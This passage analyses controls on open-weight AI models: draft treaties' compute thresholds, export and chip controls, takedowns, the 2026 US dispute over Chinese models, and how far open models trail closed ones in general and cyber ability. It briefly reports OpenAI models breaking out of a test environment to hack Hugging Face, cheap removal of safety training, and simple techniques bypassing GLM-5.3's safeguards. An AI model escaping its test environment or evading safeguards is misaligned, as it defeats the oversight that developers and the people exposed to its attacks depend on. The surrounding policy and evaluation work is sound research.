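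The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ has to report it in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. MIRI's later *Summary* repeats these thresholds.

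Several well-known public models already exceed the threshold of 10²⁴ training operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold as of mid-2025. They chose such a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same compute.

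The draft lets people keep using these models. Large groups of chips must be moved into monitored facilities, but their owners may keep running existing AI services there. The notes give the current versions of ChatGPT as an example. For open-weight models, Scher and colleagues concede that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them".

None of the draft's fifteen articles restricts the publication of finished weights as such. Article VIII comes closest. It forbids parties to publish or host prohibited research, which can include methods for training much more capable general-purpose systems. Weights result from such methods but don't describe them, so posting weights would probably not break the rule, though posting a technical report with them might. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* has a similar ban and doesn't mention weights either. The draft's Article I forbids deploying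 superintelligence, and posting a superintelligence's weights would presumably count as deployment.

This leaves a gap for new models. A company could get the inspectors' approval to train a model using 9 × 10²³ operations, then post it for anyone to download. The technical body may test the model, pause training runs and lower the thresholds for future ones, but the draft gives it no express power to block a release. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty takes effect.

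No article forbids holding weights either. Article XV, on withdrawal, comes closest. A state that withdraws must help show that it will be unable to deploy dangerous systems, which include systems above the treaty's thresholds. Read literally, this definition includes DeepSeek-R1. But the state meets this duty by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it does not have to delete any files.

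The rules on further training are much stricter. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as "post-training", which is illegal above 10²³ operations. That is 2.5 per cent of the operations DeepSeek used for R1 and 2 per cent of those used for gpt-oss-120b. The American rule of January 2025 would have allowed at least 200 times as much further training (2 × 10²⁵ operations) on a published model before export controls applied.

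Ordinary fine-tuning would usually take fewer than 10²² operations and need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The same chips would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks, so a group could go well past the approval threshold without using a monitored data centre. The definitions also leave it unclear whether several runs on the same weights count together. If they do not, a developer could avoid needing approval by dividing a large run into smaller ones.

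MIRI's proposed treaty has no release rule, but an appendix on steps governments could take now recommends working with China on standards for open-weight models. Its example of what to guard against is biological weapons. Work on these standards would prepare for the treaty and is not one of its duties.

### Why the draft tries to act early

Scher and colleagues don't restrict the use of models because they want the treaty to take effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Until such a model exists, governments need to control only training. Afterwards, they would also have to supervise what people do with finished models, which would be more invasive. They would have to do this too if a model could automate much of AI research, because it might find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware.

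They also think it is much easier to check whether a data centre is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. Training currently needs far faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could permit only slow cables and be fairly confident that nobody was training a large model. But a model doing forbidden research may look much like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

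This argument is particularly strong for open weights, because governments would have to look for everyone running a copy.

It also depends on the judgement of Scher and colleagues that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement may no longer hold. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If existing models can now do much of AI research, then by the draft's own reasoning, running them should be controlled, but the draft has no article that would control copies on small, unmonitored groups of chips.

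### Other draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) uses the same figure of 10²⁴ operations for a much broader ban. Its Article II requires states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that figure. Anyone who develops or uses a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ must show that they follow safety regulations. The draft does not mention open weights and has no exemption for existing models, so a person with DeepSeek-R1 on a rented server would be breaking the law from the day the ban took effect.

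Miotti and Wasil may not have intended this. They describe the treaty's main provision as a ban on developing systems above the threshold, and the list of forbidden acts resembles the language of weapons treaties, which they used as templates. They wrote the treaty before DeepSeek-R1 existed. Their emergency plans are also designed for a closed model. Their example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to withdraw access to its API, the connection through which other programs use a hosted model, but this does not affect downloaded weights.

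Their definition of compute counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with shorter, less precise numbers. On a strict reading, much of the work of training a modern model might not count towards the limit. The MIRI draft deals with this by converting operations to a 16-bit equivalent or counting them all, whichever gives the higher total.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow development above a compute threshold if the model passed audits. They give no figure for the threshold, which national AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes would examine models during training, and states would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The proposal also requires audits of developers' security, which would make leaks less likely. It has no rule on publication or on existing open weights.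 An institute could presumably consider a planned release when judging a model's risk, but the proposal would not require the developer of an approved model to ask again before posting the weights.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains no treaty text, but its chapter on non-proliferation proposes an international ban on releasing models above certain capability thresholds. Their example is a model as good as an expert virologist, which could help someone engineer a pathogen. They think publishing the weights of such a model may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

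This proposal is the clearest example of a release ban, and its capability threshold matches the danger better than a compute threshold would. A small model trained on virology data could cross it, while a much larger model without that skill would not. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify who would decide that a model had reached expert level, or what governments should do about one that was already public. They support mandatory government testing of safeguards but doubt that traditional licensing suits AI, because best practice changes so quickly. A release ban would still need something close to licensing, because someone would have to decide whether a model was covered before its weights were published.

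| Draft | Threshold | What it restricts | Weights already public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations (ban); 10²² (approval) | Training | Use allowed; further training illegal above 10²³ |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ operations (ban); 10²¹ (regulation) | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use | No mention; the wording would ban possession above 10²⁴ |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Compute, for safety institutes to set | Development without satisfactory audits | No mention |
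| Hendrycks and colleagues | Capability, such as expert-level virology | Release | No rule |

The thresholds in other proposals vary just as widely. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and co-authors suggest 10²⁴ operations and PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge's draft would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³, and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore above Trager's threshold and below PauseAI's. Most of the proposals in the review regulate development, which may explain why they contain so little about finished weights.

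Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a more general plan in September 2026, a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards. A framework convention usually begins with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. States could therefore join one before agreeing on what to do about weights, and negotiate a release rule afterwards. Developers would go on publishing models in the meantime.

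## What can still be controlled once weights are public

To use published weights, someone has to find a copy, load it onto suitable chips and usually adapt it, and governments can regulate many of the companies that help with those steps. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

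Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, starts with the order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. For a downloaded model, a government instead has to work through the companies that supply copies, computing power and customers. How much those companies matter depends largely on how much hardware the model needs.

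### The hardware needed to run a model

Users normally hold all of a model's weights in the chips' fast memory so that it runs at a useful speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Users often shrink large models by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), which makes them somewhat less accurate. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes.

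OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 are far smaller:

| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Minimum hardware to hold them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, 16 bits | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 H100s |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 117 billion | About 65 GB | 1 H100 |
| gpt-oss-20b, as released | 21 billion | About 14 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |

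These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the compressed Kimi K3 needs three servers in practice. A university or a well-funded criminal group could buy those. Renting all 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, at $3 per chip. Someone with a gaming PC could run the model by keeping most of the weights on disk, but would wait a very long time for each answer.

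The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3 at four bits. But Nvidia's H200s calculate at the same speed and have 141 gigabytes each, so sixteen of them would hold the model easily. A limit meant to stop people from running large models would have to count memory as well as speed.

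No plausible limit on chips would stop anyone from running gpt-oss-20b. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Gomes, notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

### Download sites

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban on dangerous open models could work better than sceptics expect. Most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all four. Kimi K3 is too large to spread around the world in minutes, which is how fast the reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says published weights spread. Its full 5,600 gigabytes would take more than twelve hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and about five days over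 a typical 100-megabit one. Storing and serving files that big also costs money, which limits how many people will host copies.

Meta's experience in 2023 is less encouraging. The LLaMA weights leaked at the start of March, and people reposted them on Hugging Face within about a day. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove them on 6 March, and it did. Two weeks later, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that fetched the weights from another server, and GitHub disabled the script the next day. But the weights were also available through a BitTorrent link on 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central host to receive a notice. By the time Meta sent the GitHub notice, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

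Meta's licence had more effect than its notices, at least on people with reputations to protect. The university researchers who built the Vicuna chatbot on LLaMA that spring at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain the originals separately. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so it had little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

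Meta wanted the files removed, but Moonshot AI wants people to download Kimi K3 and would never send a copyright notice. A government would therefore need its own takedown law to have the weights removed.

Film studios fought a longer battle over DeCSS, a short program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted it in 1999. In August 2000, a federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting the program or linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order the following year. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts. In California, the industry's licensing body argued that the code revealed its trade secrets, but lost in 2004 because the code had spread too widely to count as secret.

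The studios did better against businesses. In 2004, court orders stopped 321 Studios, an American company, from selling its DVD-copying software, and it closed that summer. VideoLAN, a nonprofit in France, still gives away a program that does the same job as DeCSS. So the lawsuits removed DVD-copying software from American shops, but anyone willing to search for it could still get it. Model weights are harder to share than a program short enough to print on a T-shirt, though the difference is less for smaller models.

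### Cloud providers and chips

A cloud provider can easily remove a banned model from the models it hosts. It is harder to stop a customer from renting bare machines and running uploaded weights on them, because the provider would have to inspect the customer's files or monitor what the machines are doing. Many customers pay for cloud services on the understanding that the provider does neither.

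US rules have mostly been based on who the customer is instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting chips remotely as the easiest option for organisations that cannot legally import them. A bill in Congress would bring some of this remote access under export control and require providers to check their customers' identities more carefully.

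The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule of 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

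The rule makes it harder for Moonshot AI to train a new model abroad or to serve customers from rented chips. It does not depend on which model the chips run, so a German company could still rent a server in Frankfurt and run Kimi K3 on it.

Chip controls can slow a developer or a hostile state, but running a model takes so few chips that even small-scale smuggling matters. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. They would make a modest cluster for training a leading model, but they could run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3 at once. Chips sold before a control took effect also keep working.

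### Businesses and fine-tuned derivatives

Companies that build products on open models are probably the easiest group to regulate, since they have addresses, customers and assets. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model onto the US market only after it passes tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. China already requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the public there, though the review mainly covers political content.

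A market ban on untested models would do little about criminals and could take useful tools away from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face asked leading closed models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack code. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company. A ban might have prevented Hugging Face from using the model.

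Derivatives are a problem for any rule that depends on tests, because the original model's results are weak evidence of how a modified copy will behave. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work in which researchers removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. European rules mostly do not regulate such copies. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

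Liability law could fill part of this gap. Gomes points to the EU's revised product-liability directive, which can make companies that deploy modified models pay for the harm those models cause. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. A company selling a medical chatbot built on Qwen has reason to worry about being held liable, but an anonymous uploader does not.

Hosting sites could also look for derivatives of a banned model. Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a site can often identify a derivative by comparing its weights with the original's. This comparison fails if someone uses the banned model's answers to train a different model, because the two then have no weights in common.

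### Expert help and model outputs

Weapons law already separates information from help in using it. Under the State Department's arms rules, an American who helps a foreign army design or operate a weapon may need approval even if all the information involved is public. An American engineer who, without approval, fine-tuned a published model to guide another country's missiles could therefore break the law without sending any controlled files.

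An article in Just Security applies similar reasoning to what models produce. American rules define controlled technology by its content, so a missile schematic is just as controlled if an AI produced it. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam works, worked with an export-control specialist to test whether publicly available models could generate such information. The article presents the results as confirmation that the problem is real.

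This gives an American company a reason to check an open model's answers before emailing them to a foreign supplier. It doesn't affect an engineer in another country who runs a copy locally, since those answers are never sent from the United States. Controls on human help will also matter less as models get better at explaining how to adapt and use open models.

### Sanctions on the developer

The main American tool against a foreign developer is the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A listing can deprive a developer of chips for its next model, but it doesn't remove files the developer has already published. It also doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading those files, because it restricts only what is sent to the developer.

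Listing can also strain diplomatic relations. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Financial sanctions could go further and forbid all dealings with a developer. But their usual legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), does not let the president block the import of "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exception when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Whether model weights qualify is an open question. Even if they do not, banks could not stop free downloads, because no payment is involved.

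### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

The US government considered nearly all these measures in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had praised American open models a year earlier, alleged in a post on X that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). He also alleged that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model by training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

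Moonshot AI denied the distillation. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to influence Kimi K3 much. Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, though his company had no commercial reason to defend a Chinese rival. These doubts do not weaken the separate claim about chips.

Officials floated a ban on Chinese models in government systems, an IEEPA emergency order, warnings from regulators and "export controls" on what American companies could obtain from abroad. The case for restriction rested on more than intellectual property. Another article in Just Security cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference between the models as released would matter less to a skilled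 attacker, who could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model.

American technology companies mostly opposed restrictions. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that their open letter warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. The letter had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but, according to Mishcon de Reya (2026), wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models and mandatory safety tests for powerful ones. Just Security's article on regulating Chinese models calls this an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors, but supports the proposed tests.

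Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July, during the argument. The Chinese news report *美国不查中国AI了！特朗普闭门会通知硅谷* (凤凰网, 2026) said that officials told the leading American laboratories in a closed meeting on 4 August that the government's voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported in early September that the administration was still considering Entity List designations and an order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable.

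The dispute produced no general ban. The November rule on chips and remote access dealt with the loophole that Kratsios had complained about but did not restrict the published weights. By then Moonshot AI had also released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

China may end up doing more than the United States to restrict Chinese weights, because it can act before its developers publish them, while American measures against downloads can only take effect afterward. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. CNAS has also described draft Chinese export controls as a possible shift away from open weights.

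### What a ban would involve

In November, when a ban was still hypothetical, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

A ban on federal use of an open-weight model would be simple to enforce and would affect few people. Making hosts liable would remove the convenient copies and push many businesses to other models. Enforcing a ban on private possession of a model the size of gpt-oss-20b would mean searching millions of machines. MacCarthy accepts that offshore servers would remain out of reach and thinks the answer is cooperation with China, similar to existing police work against online scams and child abuse.

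The sovereignty question matters most to countries that cannot train leading models themselves. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that large models need. Governments elsewhere can run a smaller open model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign company. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the June order that shut off Fable 5. The city must have started work well before the order, so the timing doesn't show that the order caused it. But the shutdown gave other governments a good reason to want a model nobody can switch off.

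Gomes argues that closing access hides the danger. He assumes that people with no supervised alternative will move to informal channels, offshore providers or smuggled chips, and he cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace rules, but those tools were mostly public services, not banned weights, and the survey did not measure how many employees obeyed. A ban could hide some use and still reduce the total. Neither Gomes nor MacCarthy has measured which effect is larger.

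Gomes would put the controls in the hardware. Chips would contain secure components that could prove to an inspector what kind of work the chips were doing (attestation) and would limit how much computing anyone could do without such proof. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Weights could then circulate freely while large-scale use remained visible.

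This would solve the cloud provider's problem of not knowing what its customers run, if the proof could distinguish a banned model from a permitted one. But Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use, the scale of the system and its effect on civil liberties are obstacles. Smugglers who evade export controls would also have a strong reason to keep a supply of older chips. And a system that monitors large clusters would not detect a small model on a laptop, so it becomes less useful as small models become more capable.

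## How capable the public models are, and how far they trail

The value of a control list depends on how good the public models already are and how quickly they match the best closed ones. Several groups measured how far public models lagged in 2026, and their estimates range from about two to eight months.

### The capability floor

The capability floor is the best performance anyone can get from public weights by modifying them and using the best tools available at the time. Each kind of task has its own floor, because the public model that is best at finding software flaws may not be the best at biology.

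The floor can only rise. Let M(t) be the set of models whose weights are public at time t, and X(t) the set of known ways to modify or equip them. Let P(m, x) be the score of model m on a fixed task when someone uses it with method x. The floor is then:

F(t) = the maximum of P(m, x) over all m in M(t) and all x in X(t)

Nobody can withdraw a published model, and methods rarely get lost, so the public supply of both only grows. The highest capability available to the public can therefore rise or stay the same, but not fall. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, it would still rise, but more slowly.

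A public model's capability can sometimes appear to fall. A chip shortage can make a large model too expensive for some people to run, though others will still have the hardware. Software companies can also fix the flaws that a model exploits, so a model that could break into last year's browsers may fail against this year's, even though it is as capable as before.

Test scores usually understate what public models can do, because testers mostly run a model as its developer released it and have limited time to find the best way to use it.

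### Lag in general capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. To measure the lag for each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

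The size of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, to allow for chance. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which a slightly worse model can easily do. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

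Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows the difference. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On scores alone, it had not caught up with a five-month-old model. But the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap so much that the two could count as level under the lenient test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones, roughly level with GPT-5. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

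CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

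Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag, which is also the shortest, using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model equalled a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

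The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at under a year. The later estimates are all under a year too, and most are well under.

### Lag in cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking ability separately, because it is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

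The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Across the tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker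 evidence because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and in April GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would make the same jumps.

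Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

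However, one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps. The floor is the best performance anyone can get, so that run matters more than the average. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent runs have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the simulated network had no defenders. In a real network, somebody might notice the first failed attempt and block the next.

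Open models moved closer to the leading closed models with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic, where the researchers work, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability only five months before the paper. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

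Anthropic sells a rival to GLM-5.3, but Epoch's experiments support Anthropic's view of what the model can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. The same approach failed on Chrome.

Epoch also has a version of its index for cyber tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This put the best open model six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

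| Measurement | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
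| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

AISI's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because they stopped counting at different points. AISI compared the release dates of open and closed models, while Epoch counted up to the day of its analysis. Under Epoch's method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then drops. If Epoch had stopped counting when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, its estimate of the cyber lag would have been four to five months. The rise from AISI's figures in July to Epoch's in October is therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

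The lag also varies by field. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for open models on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The widest disagreement is over which tests to trust. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick ones on which the model happened to do badly. The gap was small on some of its tests and very large on others:

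| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% |

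Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they know about, and Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models' scores drop more than closed models' when the tests are private. This is probably part of the explanation, but DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The science questions may also have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, since both models scored at least 90 per cent.

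Two indexes from the same firm can also give different results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). On the Progress Index, which Raschka chose because it keeps one scale over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro only tied Fable 5.1.

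Test scores may also overstate how well open models do real work. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but that the closed ones did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open ones struggled even with those. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought that Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was about six months behind. Weakness at office work matters more to an employer than to a treaty's drafters, because GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox regardless of how well it could draft a report.

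All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have built but not offered to the public. The true lag behind the best existing models is therefore longer than measured, by an amount outsiders cannot check.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability, because when closed models improve quickly, an open model can be a few months behind and still much weaker. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60.

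### What raises the floor after a release

Public models can become more capable without anyone training a new one from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a post-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Anyone with the older weights could have attempted similar post-training, though few people have the skills, data and computing power to do it as well as the original developers.

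A model can do more with the same weights if the program around it lets it run code, keep notes and try again after a failure. The wording of the instructions also makes a difference. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 its mathematics problems with instructions that Z.ai had written, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without those instructions. AISI made no special effort to find the best set-up for open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what those models can do.

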